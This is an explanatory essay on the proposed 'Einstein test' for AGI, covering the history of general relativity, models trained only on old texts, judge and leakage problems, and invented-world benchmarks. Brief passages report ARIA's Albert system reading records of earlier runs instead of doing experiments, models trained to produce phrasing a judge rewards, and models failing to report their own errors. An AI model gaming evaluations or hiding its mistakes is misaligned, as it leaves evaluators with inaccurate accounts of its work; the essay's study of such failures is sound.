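On a flat sheet, the distance ds between two nearby points is given by Pythagoras's theorem, ds² = dx² + dy². On a curved surface, the formula becomes ds² = g₁₁dx² + 2g₁₂dx dy + g₂₂dy², where the coefficients g₁₁, g₁₂ and g₂₂ can vary from place to place. A surface needs three coefficients at each point, and four-dimensional spacetime needs ten. Riemann had shown how to calculate the curvature from the coefficients alone. Newton's theory describes gravity with a single number at each point, which Einstein replaced with the ten coefficients. In Einstein's theory, falling bodies follow the straightest paths through the curved spacetime that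 these coefficients describe.

All of this mathematics was in print by 1901. Einstein had to find out that it existed and then learn it, while a machine trained on all the published literature would start with it. The machine would still need a reason to connect an obscure branch of geometry with falling bodies.

The machine would also need an equation that specifies how much curvature a given amount of matter produces. Finding this equation held Einstein up for years. He and Grossmann wrote one very close to the right one in their notes, but rejected it because they believed, wrongly, that it did not reduce to Newton's law for weak gravity. In 1913 they published different equations, which Einstein had built from physical requirements such as the conservation of energy. *Nature is the Realisation of the Simplest Conceivable Mathematical Ideas* (Norton, 2000) reports that Einstein later blamed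 his neglect of mathematical simplicity for a three-year delay.

In November 1915 he abandoned the 1913 equations and sent the Prussian Academy four papers in four weeks. The last, on 25 November, contained the equations that textbooks now write as

R_ik − ½ g_ik R = (8πG/c⁴) T_ik

The left side measures curvature. On the right, T_ik describes the energy, momentum and pressure of matter, and G is the constant from Newton's law of gravity.

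The mathematician David Hilbert heard Einstein lecture on the unfinished theory in the summer of 1915 and presented his own theory in Göttingen on 20 November. Historians still argue over whether that version contained the final equations, because part of the surviving printer's proofs is missing. His speed suggests that someone strong in mathematics could get from Einstein's assumptions to the equations, or near them, in a few months.

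### Two numbers a grader can check

A machine might write its theory in an unfamiliar form. To decide whether the theory is equivalent to Einstein's, a grader can start by asking for two numbers.

The first is how far starlight bends as it grazes the Sun. For the Sun, the quantity GM/c², where M is its mass, comes to 1.477 kilometres, and its radius R is about 696,000 kilometres. On the reasoning of 1911 the angle is

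2GM/(c²R) = 2 × 1.477 / 696,000 = 4.24 millionths of a radian

or about 0.87 arcseconds. (Einstein's 0.83 came from less accurate figures for the Sun.) In the full theory the angle is 4GM/(c²R), about 1.75 arcseconds, roughly the width of a small coin seen from more than two kilometres away. The 1911 calculation included only the effect of gravity on time. Space near the Sun is curved as well, and that adds an equal amount.

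The factor of two is useful to a grader. A machine that answers 0.87 arcseconds may only be repeating the 1911 paper. It may not need that paper, because Johann Georg von Soldner had published 0.84 in 1804 by treating light as particles that fall under Newton's law. Nobody had published 1.75, and nobody measured the bending until 1919.

The second number concerns Mercury, whose orbit is an ellipse that slowly rotates. After astronomers subtracted the pull of the other planets, a small part of this rotation remained unexplained. General relativity gives an extra rotation per orbit of 6πGM/(c²a(1 − e²)), where a is the orbit's average radius, 57.9 million kilometres, and e measures how stretched the orbit is, 0.206 for Mercury.

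6π × 1.477 / (57,900,000 × 0.958) = 0.502 millionths of a radian

That is 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, and Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds.

This is weaker evidence than the first number, because astronomers had known the answer since 1882 and a machine could build a theory to fit it, as people did. In 1898 a German schoolteacher, Paul Gerber, published a formula equivalent to the one above, but he derived it from a faulty argument about the speed of gravity. That formula could be in the training data under any of the proposed cutoffs. The grader should therefore ask for the derivation and check that the machine did not adjust anything to get 43.

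### Why general relativity needs the numbers

The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström developed a rival theory of gravity between 1912 and 1914, and a grader working from a verbal description could easily mistake it for Einstein's. To change as little as possible, Nordström kept special relativity and described gravity with one number at each point, as Newton had. With several suggestions from Einstein, he built the theory so that inertial mass (a body's resistance to being pushed) equals gravitational mass (how strongly gravity pulls it).

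In Nordström's theory, energy balanced only if rods changed length and clocks changed speed as they moved through a gravitational field, so nobody could measure the flat spacetime he had started with. Early in 1914 Einstein and Adriaan Fokker showed that it was a theory of curved spacetime with the equation R = kT, where R is a single number for the curvature, T is a single number for the matter, and k is a constant. Norton points out that Einstein did not yet have the equations of general relativity, and thought at the time that no equations of that type could be physically acceptable.

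Nordström's theory agrees with special relativity, treats gravity as curvature and predicts that clocks run slow near the Sun. Its equation even resembles Einstein's final equations. But the theory stretches space and time by the same factor at each point, which leaves the paths of light unchanged, so it predicts that starlight does not bend. It also predicts that Mercury's orbit turns the wrong way, by about 7 arcseconds a century.

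| Theory | Bending of starlight at the Sun's edge (arcseconds) | Extra turn of Mercury's orbit per century (arcseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein, 1911 | 0.87 | No definite prediction |
| Einstein and Grossmann, 1913 | 0.87 | 18 |
| Nordström, 1913–14 | 0 | −7 |
| General relativity, 1915 | 1.75 | 43 |

Modern measurements agree with the last row, but physicists in 1913 could not have chosen between the theories so easily. There were no results yet on the bending of light, and Einstein's attempt to explain Mercury with his 1913 theory had failed, according to the introduction to the volume of his collected papers that covers these years. According to Physics Today's *The amiable Einstein and Nordström*, he presented Nordström's theory in Vienna in September 1913 as a viable alternative to his own. A machine that arrived at Nordström's theory from 1911 data would have done excellent physics,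 but it would fail under a rule that requires equivalence to the historical theory.

### Zahavy's argument that Einstein had to jump

Zahavy also uses this history to argue that Einstein's axioms came from abduction, or guessing at an explanation, rather than from induction or deduction. His evidence against induction is that Newton's law was extremely accurate and that experiments had found inertial and gravitational mass equal to within about one part in a billion. Astronomers could explain Mercury's orbit by proposing an undiscovered planet near the Sun, which they named Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its errors would therefore have had almost no error to reduce.

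Zahavy thinks Einstein's guess depended on having a body. Einstein imagined what the physicist in the box would feel, recognised it as weight and concluded that acceleration and gravity were the same thing. Zahavy quotes Einstein as saying that words did not seem to play any role in his thinking. On this view, a language model can't make the guess because it has only words.

Zahavy's reading of the history mostly holds up. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, also call the discovery neither inductive nor deductive. They knew of no AI that had discovered a new physical principle by July 2026. But Einstein could work from the measured equality of inertial and gravitational mass, and from the contradiction between Newton's theory and special relativity. Zahavy accepts that an AI might notice such a contradiction.

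His evidence about machines is much weaker than his account of the history. He cites studies from 2024 and 2025 in which models struggled to work out the rules of arithmetic or learned flawed representations of the systems they were predicting. Those are failures of particular models, and models have changed a great deal since.

The step from needing abduction to needing a body is harder to defend. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy concedes that language models can do ordinary abduction, such as matching symptoms to a disease, and denies only that they can invent a cause nobody has described. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, offer a counterexample to the need for a body from 1900, when Max Planck proposed that matter exchanges energy with radiation in fixed units. They say he was reacting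 to a prediction of infinite energy. That history is doubtful, since he was trying to justify a formula that fitted new measurements, but the counterexample holds because neither account has him imagining a bodily sensation.

In *Abduction Without a Body?*, Farmer (2026) accepts that a body can help with abduction but denies that every case needs one. He focuses on what he calls identity abduction, the guess that two separately developed structures are the same. In his example, a model looked at a figure from gravitational-wave research, proposed that the figure's mathematics matched a method for mapping mass from distorted images of galaxies, and then verified the match. Farmer says that one case can refute the claim that models can never do this, but can't show that they do it reliably. Einstein's equivalence principle can also be seen as an identity, between inertial and gravitational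 mass.

### Another route to the same equations

The best reply to Zahavy is that general relativity can be reached without Einstein's thought experiment. Balani and Panda credit this reply to Yong Zheng-Xin, who pointed to a derivation by the physicist Richard Feynman. Feynman began with special relativity and quantum theory, supposed that a particle called the graviton carries gravity, and reached Einstein's equations largely by deduction. Nobody could have followed that exact route in 1911, because the quantum theory it uses did not exist yet.

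But physicists can make much the same argument without quantum theory, and Nordström had already gone part of the way. He tried the simplest field, with one number at each point, and the need for consistency alone led him to curved spacetime. A machine could then try the next simplest fields. One with four numbers at each point, like electromagnetism, fails because it makes masses repel each other. One with ten, whose own energy also produces gravity, leads to general relativity. Choosing to search this way still takes judgement, but it does not require Einstein's thought experiment about a person falling off a roof.

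Norton's *Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics* also weakens Zahavy's case. It argues that the equivalence principle guided Einstein but is a dubious logical foundation for his final theory. The conservation of energy and momentum led Einstein to his 1913 equations, which even contradicted the principle. If the final theory does not rest on the principle, a machine could perhaps reach it without making that jump.

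Experiments have so far tested only part of the jump. Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, gave models incomplete tables that had an obvious completion, then added constraints that ruled it out. Three models found the one correct alternative in 159 of 162 trials, which shows that they could abandon a default answer. However, the researchers supplied both the constraints and the form of the answer, and Zahavy's argument is about where those come from.

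The Einstein test could settle the matter only if the training data stopped before Einstein's 1907 article, for example in 1906, which is earlier than the cutoff Hassabis usually suggests. If a language model trained on everything up to 1911 produced general relativity, Zahavy could reply that the jump was already in that article and that the model had done the deductive work he always thought plausible.

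## Attempts to run the test on models trained on old texts

Nobody has yet run the Einstein test under Benrimoh and colleagues' rules, which call for a committee, a concealed choice of discovery and experiments on request. But a few people have trained language models only on old text, and one of them, Michael Hla, asked his model to come up with quantum mechanics and relativity.

### GPT-1900

Hla, an independent AI researcher, built GPT-1900 in a project called Machina Mirabilis. The model has 3.3 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Hla trained it on about 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text from before 1900. Its physics training used about 2,600 works.

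A model that has only learned to continue text is hard to test, because it may respond to a question by writing another question. Hla therefore trained GPT-1900 further on about 53,000 pairs of questions and answers written by a modern language model. He then used reinforcement learning, in which GPT-1900 wrote answers, a judge model scored them, and the training program adjusted the parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

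In his prompts, he lists assumptions of classical physics and asks the model which one fails. One of the phenomena he gave it was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Heinrich Hertz observed the effect in 1887, and in 1902 Philipp Lenard reported that brighter light does not make the electrons come out faster. A wave theory of light struggles to explain Lenard's finding, which a prompt has to supply if the model's cutoff is 1900. In 1905, Einstein proposed that light carries its energy in separate packets, and that the energy of each packet depends on the light's colour.

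GPT-1900 came close to half of this. It suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, according to 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a summary of Philip Ball's *Nature* feature on such experiments. The model may have been echoing George Stokes, who in 1897 explained the newly discovered X-rays as a long succession of independent pulses in the ether. A collection of nineteenth-century physics could easily include his theory. The model did not develop the idea further.

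For general relativity, Hla gave GPT-1900 Einstein's thought experiment about a physicist in an accelerating lift. The model still failed, as it did on most of the problems. According to 张, it produced plausible-sounding physics but was usually imitating the phrasing of old books without understanding how the phenomena were connected. This doesn't count for or against Zahavy's claim that language models cannot make Einstein's jump, because Hla's prompt supplied the jump. The model failed at the deductive work, which Zahavy thinks a language model could plausibly do.

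### A model from 1930

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a larger model of the same kind, which they call "vintage". It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because American copyright has expired on works up to that date.

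Hassabis's version of the test would not work on Talkie, because its training data includes relativity. Levine and colleagues suggest later targets, such as Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and the 1942 patent for xerography, the process behind the photocopier. They have not reported trying either, but they have measured two simpler things.

They used the model to measure the surprise of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from *The New York Times*. If a model gives a text probability p, the text's surprise is −log₂ p bits, so the result of a coin toss has one bit. Surprise per character rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

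They also showed vintage models a few programs in Python, a language that appeared about sixty years after the cutoff, and asked them to write new ones. With 100 attempts at each problem, the models solved only a small share, and every correct program was either a single simple line or a slight change to an example. In the best case, given a function that moves each letter five places along the alphabet, talkie wrote the function that moves it back by changing a plus sign to a minus. It had generalised to something absent from its training data, but the task was far simpler than the mathematics of curved spacetime.

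### Later knowledge in old books

Text written after the cutoff got into talkie's training data because library catalogues sometimes misdate books and publishers add new forewords and footnotes to old ones. When someone asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt, who was elected two years after the cutoff, and listed laws from his New Deal. The 13-billion-parameter version can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. 张 reports that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.

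Talkie's answer about Roosevelt was partly wrong. It gave 1937 as the end of his presidency and dated the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933 to 1935. Leaked knowledge can evidently reach a model in fragments and come out garbled. This is a problem for grading physics answers, because a vague, half-right answer about relativity might come from a model that had read one modern footnote on it or from a model close to discovering it.

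Levine and colleagues tried to keep later writing out of the training data by discarding documents that contained short runs of words out of place for their stated date. A filter that judges whole documents can miss one modern footnote in a long book, and the researchers are working on better filters. For an Einstein test, examiners could also search the training data for the vocabulary of the target theory. Before the test, they could question the model about the physics of the following decade and disqualify it if it answered any of the questions correctly. Questions about presidents would not be enough, because the training data might include a leaked page about the physics of light but nothing about later presidents.

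Scanning the books can also introduce later knowledge. Older text-recognition software makes many mistakes, but newer systems based on language models sometimes insert modern facts into the text they are supposed to copy. Levine and colleagues are building their own recognition system for historical text.

### Modern teachers

Hla's 53,000 questions and answers came from a model trained on many texts about relativity. Even if no answer mentioned relativity, the choice of questions could reveal which puzzles later proved important, and the answers could teach a twentieth-century way of approaching them.

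Levine and colleagues used etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and letter-writing guides from the period to begin training talkie to answer questions. After that, they too relied on modern models. They used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers during reinforcement learning, and talkie's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. A final round of training used conversations between talkie and another Claude model. After reinforcement learning, an earlier version of talkie wrote in the numbered lists typical of internet articles.

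Nobody had told that version about the internet. It had learned the habit from a modern judge's preferences, and training could pass on a preference for relativistic-sounding physics in the same way. Each choice between two answers conveys at most one bit of information, but training uses a great many of them.

Levine and colleagues hope to eventually use vintage models as the judges. For physics, developers could also train a model on exam papers and textbook exercises from the period, and a simple program could often check the answers. That would make the model better at solving problems without exposing it to anyone who knows what Einstein did.

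### Hints in the question

Hla's prompts contain a large hint. A model that guesses which of five listed assumptions fails will be right 20% of the time. The prompt also reveals that one of them does fail, which physicists in 1900 did not know. Lorentz, for example, still believed in the ether. For special relativity, the list would presumably have to include the assumption that all observers share one time. Few physicists had noticed that this was an assumption, so listing it gives the model a good part of Einstein's insight.

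Examiners could check for this with control questions about puzzles that had ordinary solutions. Astronomers around 1900 could not explain certain small irregularities in the Moon's motion. The cause turned out to be the Earth's slightly uneven rotation, so Newton's law did not need to change. A model that rejects Newton's law whenever it is prompted to would answer correctly about Mercury but not about the Moon.

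Researchers could also ask the same question with different amounts of help. *PHYSGYM* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) is a set of simulated physics problems in which the researcher controls how much background knowledge the model gets. A vintage model could similarly be given only an observation at first, then the observation with the puzzle it creates, and finally the list of assumptions. Its score would be the least help it needed to answer the question.

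### Graders who know the ending

A modern judge may read the right answer into a phrase like "separate pulses" because that answer is already familiar. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because it trains the model to produce whatever the judge rewards. Sentences that sound like quantum theory may score well without any physical reasoning to support them, much as numbered lists presumably did with talkie's judge.

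Judge models are also erratic. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, had a Claude model and a GPT model grade the same physics answers and had a human reviewer settle their disagreements. The reviewer sided with the GPT judge in 14 of 17 disputes on one set of problems and in 2 of 12 on another. On a third set, the GPT judge had to check answers against a list of forbidden words. In 16 of the 18 disputes there, it flagged a word that either did not appear in the answer or was not on the list.

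Graders can also fail correct answers. Physicists working with Yale University re-examined 250 answers that benchmarks had marked wrong and found only 12 real physics errors, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026). After the researchers repaired the faulty questions, some models' scores rose from as low as 30% to as high as 94%. Such errors matter more in an Einstein test, which has one question, or perhaps five or ten, than in a benchmark with hundreds of questions, where they partly average out.

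The best remedy is to ask for a number. General relativity says the Sun bends starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, so an answer of 0.87 is wrong however well it is argued. For the photoelectric effect, the grader could ask how the electrons' maximum energy changes with the frequency of the light. The correct answer is that it rises in a straight line, with the same slope for every metal. Where the result is a matter of interpretation, as with the ether, human experts would still have to decide, preferably without knowing which answers came from the machine.

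Because leakage is so common, a surprising success would deserve more suspicion than a failure. If a model the size of GPT-1900 produced the equations of general relativity, it would be far more likely to have copied them from a later textbook that leaked into its training data than to have derived them.

### How little old text there is

Hla was trained on 22 billion tokens, whereas Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion, nearly 700 times as many. Developers cannot make up for this just by building a larger model, because a much larger model trained on the same text would tend to memorise it. According to a widely used rule from DeepMind's 2022 research, training makes the most efficient use of a given amount of computing at about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, 22 billion tokens suit a model of about 1.1 billion parameters, and talkie's 260 billion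 tokens exactly suit its 13 billion parameters.

Text quality is another problem. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised that to 70%. Equations are probably transcribed less accurately than prose, since older recognition software works poorly on all but the simplest page layouts. Talkie's data are also almost entirely in English, whereas Einstein and Minkowski published in German, and Ricci in Italian and French.

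Levine and colleagues think they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original 2022 ChatGPT. In April 2026 they were training a model comparable to GPT-3, its 2020 predecessor. A cutoff of 1911 would leave less text, because it would exclude two decades of newspapers, journals and books. So even the most optimistic plan would produce a model that, before any further training, is several years behind today's best.

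A small model's failure is therefore weak evidence about the method used to build it. A method might be able to find relativity with enough data, but have only a 1% chance with as little as GPT-1900 had. It would then fail 99% of the time, while a method that could never find relativity would fail 100% of the time, so observing a failure would barely change the odds between them.

If a model trained on old texts fails the test, a comparison model can help explain why. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie with the same design and amount of computing, but on text from the web. The twin did better on average in standard tests. About half of its advantage in knowledge disappeared when they removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930, and the two models were similar in basic language understanding and numeracy. An examiner could ask such a twin, which has read about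 general relativity, to work out the bending of light from the finished equations. If the twin failed, nobody should expect the old-text model to find the equations themselves.

### A discovery from after the cutoff

Researchers who want to test the most capable models cannot use models trained only on old text. In his 2025 essay *The Einstein AI model*, Thomas Wolf suggests testing a model on a recent discovery that it should not yet know about. Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, a company that distributes open AI models, thinks AI benchmarks reward the same skill as school does, which is answering questions whose answers are already known. He would rather see whether a model starts asking the right questions about a subject that is new to it.

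Examiners could take an existing model whose training data end in, say, January, turn off its web access and give it the problem behind a discovery published in June. This avoids the shortage of data completely, and the examiners don't have to train anything.

Wolf acknowledges that a suitable discovery is hard to find, because most models have been trained on nearly everything available. He guesses that science produces one or two real paradigm shifts a year, so a six-month gap would contain about one, though it might not be recognisable at the time. In his example, researchers knew about the bacterial DNA sequences called CRISPR in the 1980s, about 25 years before Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using them to edit genes. If examiners waited for a Nobel committee to confirm that a discovery was important, every current model would already have been trained on texts about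 it.

A recent discovery is also closer to the training data than general relativity was to the physics of 1906. By the time a paper appears, the researchers have usually given talks and published preliminary results, and rival groups may be close behind. A model that found the answer might have had much of the groundwork already, like a physicist in 1904 who had read Lorentz and Poincaré on the way to special relativity. Each discovery also soon enters the training data, so examiners cannot reuse the problem to test whether next year's models have improved.

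### Zhang's three worlds

Examiners can also invent a world whose laws nobody has written about. Zhang used two such worlds and a historical one to test Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the leading models in the first half of 2026.

Each model read 10 to 12 everyday descriptions of what an observer in that world would see. It had to propose the smallest set of rules that explained them all, without using standard physics terms such as "force" or "inertia". In a second session it rewrote its rules so that somebody else could apply them. In a third it used them to predict what would happen in new situations, and in a fourth it looked for mistakes in its own work. The model kept nothing between sessions except its written answers. Zhang fixed the marking criteria before collecting any data. A failure in any of the first three sessions failed the whole attempt, and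 in the first two worlds a model could also fail for organising its rules badly.

| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A push sets an object's speed | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotle's physics | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Everything shrinks by 1% a second | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

In the first world, force equals mass times velocity (F = mv) instead of mass times acceleration, so a block reaches its full speed the moment someone starts to pull it and stops the moment they let go. Gemini kept reverting to ordinary physics and failed to work out the rules in four of its five attempts. GPT-5.5 got the physics right every time but failed three times because its rules were repetitive or badly organised. Without the marks for organisation, the models would have passed 9 of 15 attempts instead of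 6.

The second world follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavy things fall faster and a cart stops when nobody pushes it. The models had certainly read about this theory, nearly always as a mistake that Galileo and Newton corrected, but they had difficulty reasoning within it. Claude predicted that a feather in an airless chamber would fall straight down, although Aristotle's physics does not allow a vacuum. Some of Zhang's marking was severe. When Claude wrote in another attempt that it would not import the standard answer, that a feather falls just like an iron ball, Zhang counted even this as a lapse into modern physics.

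In the third world, every quantity that an observer can measure directly, such as the temperature of a cup or the spin of a top, loses 1% of its value each second. If a weight on a spring starts with a swing of 10 centimetres, its swing after 100 seconds is 10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 3.7 centimetres. No model predicted a change in the wrong direction, but 23 of the 60 numerical predictions were the wrong size. Typically the model assumed that some hidden energy was decaying and calculated the measurable quantities from that. Since the energy of a spring depends on the square of its swing, an energy loss of 1% a second would shrink the swing by only about 0.5% a second, to about 6.1 centimetres after 100 seconds.

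Some of those errors may come from the world itself, because its law cannot hold for every quantity at once. If the radius of an orbit shrinks by 1%, the area inside it shrinks by about 2%. The examiner has to decide which quantities obey the law directly, so a model that chose differently was not necessarily reasoning badly. But models most often failed the first session for a more basic reason. They described the decay of each object separately, without seeing that a single rate applied to all of them.

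张 reports that Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues found a similar weakness in a different kind of model. They gave an AI model data on many simulated planetary systems, all of which obeyed Newton's law of gravity, and looked for the law in what it had learned. The model had learned a different law for each system, and all of them were wrong. Newton explained the fall of an apple and the motion of the Moon with one law, so this is a serious failure for any machine meant to find theories.

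Perhaps the most worrying result came from Zhang's fourth session, in which the models usually failed to report their own errors. Among the attempts that contained an error, they reported none in 5 of 6 in the first world, 7 of 9 in the second and 10 of 15 in the third. Einstein found general relativity partly by recognising that his 1913 equations were wrong, and a machine that cannot recognise its own mistakes would have stopped there. However, each model made only five attempts per world, which is too few to rank the models, and companies have since released stronger ones.

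### ARIA's Albert Benchmark

ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes a test in which models can do experiments, which Zhang's models could not. ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, built a system called Albert in which a language model plays several parts. A "theorist" proposes hypotheses and experiments, a "director" chooses one to test, and a "technician" runs the experiment with three to six simulated instruments. The cycle repeats for up to 24 hours, until the director submits a theory.

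ARIA put Albert into five invented worlds, covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect, each with about five hidden rules. GPT-5.5 found all five rules in chemistry, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found only two. In the world of cause and effect, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three rules in ecology, genetics or physics, and some rules in those worlds were not found by any model. Scores had risen considerably in the six months before June 2026, so these results probably understate what current models can do.

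ARIA's scoring is much more generous than Zhang's. Each model had three runs in each world, and ARIA counted the best one. If a model finds a given rule in 30% of its runs, it has a 66% chance of finding it at least once in three. ARIA also did not penalize false rules, so a model could raise its score by submitting every rule it had considered, whereas a physicist would not get credit for general relativity by publishing it among many false laws.

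Early trials also had a new kind of leakage, because Albert could see the records of previous runs and sometimes read them instead of doing the experiments. ARIA now isolates each run. It also keeps the details of the worlds secret so that they stay out of training data, which means outsiders cannot check whether the rules are fair or how hard they are. ARIA itself asks whether a world that a language model helped to design might unfairly favour such models.

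Examiners can use invented worlds to test the best models, as often as they like, on laws those models cannot have read about. But the examiners have to devise the laws themselves, which limits how deep the laws can be. Somebody at ARIA thought of each rule and knew that the instruments could reveal it, whereas Einstein could not be sure that a better theory of gravity existed or that he could find it with the evidence available. All of Zhang's laws can be stated in familiar terms such as push, speed and weight. General relativity needed a new idea of what gravity is, and benchmark designers cannot be expected to come up with an idea like that for each test.

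Zhang's first two worlds preserve one part of Einstein's task, because a model has to give up a theory that nearly everything in its training data supports, as Einstein had to give up Newton's. In the F = mv world, though, the observations clearly contradict ordinary physics, while those available in 1911 agreed with Newton's law almost perfectly. The Aristotelian world is closer to Einstein's situation in this respect, because ordinary physics can also explain everyday sights such as rising smoke or a cart that slows down when nobody pushes it.

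### Famous discoveries in disguise

In *AInstein*, a 2025 project, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues test modern models on real discoveries. They restate a landmark result as a puzzle, remove the specialist vocabulary and ask the model to reconstruct the solution. In a larger experiment, they took the problems from 1,214 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Models could find workable and sometimes original solutions, but their success depended heavily on how the problem was worded.

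Unlike an invented world, such a puzzle can be as deep as the discovery behind it. But the model may have read the original, and rewording it does not remove that knowledge. The small model recognised relativity even when every symbol had been renamed. Using recent papers reduces this risk, though most are much less profound than relativity. Such puzzles also share a problem with Hla's prompts, because the person who writes them knows the solution and chooses which facts to include, whereas Einstein had to select the facts himself from everything physicists knew.

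## Does the Einstein test set the bar too high?

Hardly anyone could have discovered general relativity, yet nobody concludes that most people lack general intelligence. This is the main objection to requiring a pass on the Einstein test, and it can be written as a short argument:

1. Ordinary people have general intelligence.
2. Almost no ordinary person could have discovered general relativity.
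3. So something can have general intelligence and be unable to discover general relativity.
4. So passing the Einstein test is not necessary for general intelligence.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, went further in February 2026, replying that Hassabis had described superintelligence. If so, the test would be beyond even the best humans.

Hassabis had answered the same complaint a month earlier. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, Kantrowitz (2026) suggested to him that people would call a machine superintelligent if it had all the abilities he wanted. "Of course not," Hassabis replied, because individual humans such as Einstein and Feynman had come up with new theories. He reserves the word for abilities that no human brain has, such as thinking in 14 dimensions.

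### The physicists who missed it

The second premise is easy to defend, because people far more capable than average had the chance to discover general relativity and did not. Only a handful of the world's thousand or so academic physicists in the early 1900s tried to replace Newton's theory of gravity. Einstein later recalled that Max Planck advised him against trying, because he would not succeed, and nobody would believe him if he did.

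Nordström produced a consistent theory in which gravity does not bend starlight. Max Abraham, an expert on electron physics, let the speed of light vary with gravity in 1912 and had to give up special relativity. Gustav Mie looked for a single theory of matter, electricity and gravity, and accepted that inertial and gravitational mass would differ slightly. Grossmann knew the mathematics of curved spaces and still published the wrong equations. Hilbert came closest to Einstein's theory, after hearing Einstein explain his assumptions.

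If these five and Einstein took the test, only one of the six would pass, or two on a generous view of Hilbert. Einstein himself would have failed if he had died in October 1915, a month before he succeeded, though his mind was the same then. Any sensible account of general intelligence would include both Max Abraham and Einstein as he was that October.

A machine that had read everything in print might do better than these physicists even if it reasoned no better than they did. Grossmann's example suggests that the advantage of wide reading is limited, since he already knew the mathematics.

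### What human brains can do as a kind

In his answer to Kantrowitz, as in his remarks to Manyika, Hassabis bases his standard on what the human brain is capable of. "It's rare, but it's possible with the human brain architecture," he said of inventing new theories. On this view, it doesn't matter that an ordinary person fails to match Einstein.

In the podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (Google DeepMind, 2025), his DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg points out that a machine could do everything typical people do while its builders still lacked some of the "recipes and algorithms" behind extraordinary human achievements. So a test of whether AI researchers have reproduced the whole of human intelligence has to include those achievements.

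But Hassabis applies this standard more strictly to machines than to people. Humans meet it only collectively, yet he wants one machine to meet all of it. He told Kantrowitz that an AGI would have to be able to create a new theory of physics and a new genre of art, as Picasso did, and have the physical control of an elite athlete. If the brain's architecture qualifies because some brains succeed, then a method of building AI should qualify when some of the systems it produces succeed, even if each is good at something different.

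Musk's complaint is wrong about the Einstein test alone, because equalling one human at one task is not superintelligence. It is closer to right about Hassabis's requirements as a whole, because a machine that equalled the best person in every field would be far more capable than any individual, even if it did not beat any of those people in their own field.

Researchers at Google DeepMind, including Legg, give Musk some support. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) reserve "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) for a system that beats large groups of experts at virtually everything. Their example of such a group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. Matching Einstein falls well short of that. But they say a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would "arguably" also be a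 form of superintelligence, somewhere between AGI and their ASI.

### Counting the copies

Another defence of the test is that a machine should face a harder standard than a person because its owner can copy it. A company that has trained one system can run many copies day and night and let them pool what they learn. Legg compares the brain, which runs on about 20 watts, with a data centre that draws 200 megawatts, as much power as ten million brains. For a machine on that scale, the whole human species, including Einstein, seems a fairer comparison than one ordinary person.

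The point about resources is sound, but copying may add less than it seems to. Suppose one run of a system has a 0.1% chance of finding general relativity. If the runs are independent, a thousand of them have a 63% chance of at least one success. But copies of a model share its blind spots. If a blind spot causes the failure, as one often did in Zhang's shrinking world, all thousand copies will fail in the same way.

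The physicists of 1911 differed from one another much more than copies of an AI model do. In a thousand copies of any one of Einstein's colleagues, none would have insisted as stubbornly as Einstein did that all bodies fall at exactly the same rate.

The defence also confuses two questions. What a million copies of a system can discover together is important, but it is a different question from whether the system has general intelligence. A country's scientific output likewise depends partly on its population. Iceland has won fewer Nobel Prizes than the United States, but we don't conclude from this that Icelanders are less intelligent than Americans.

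### If only a pass counts

A defender of the test can also accept the whole argument and say that passing was meant to be sufficient for general intelligence, not necessary. A Nobel Prize in physics is good evidence that someone is a good physicist, even though most good physicists never win one. Benrimoh and colleagues take roughly this position.

This answers the objection completely, but it limits what the test can show. A pocket calculator would fail the Einstein test, but a machine with the abilities of an ordinary person would almost certainly fail it too, so nobody could use a failure to argue that AGI has not arrived.

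Hassabis does argue this way. He told Kantrowitz that current systems were "nowhere near" the highest human creativity, however many Erdős problems they solved. (The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, some of which AI systems had begun to solve.) He concluded that AGI was five to ten years away. The argument works only if AGI requires that kind of creativity, so he cannot also say that passing the test is sufficient but not necessary. Of the three replies, only the one about the human brain as a kind fits his words.

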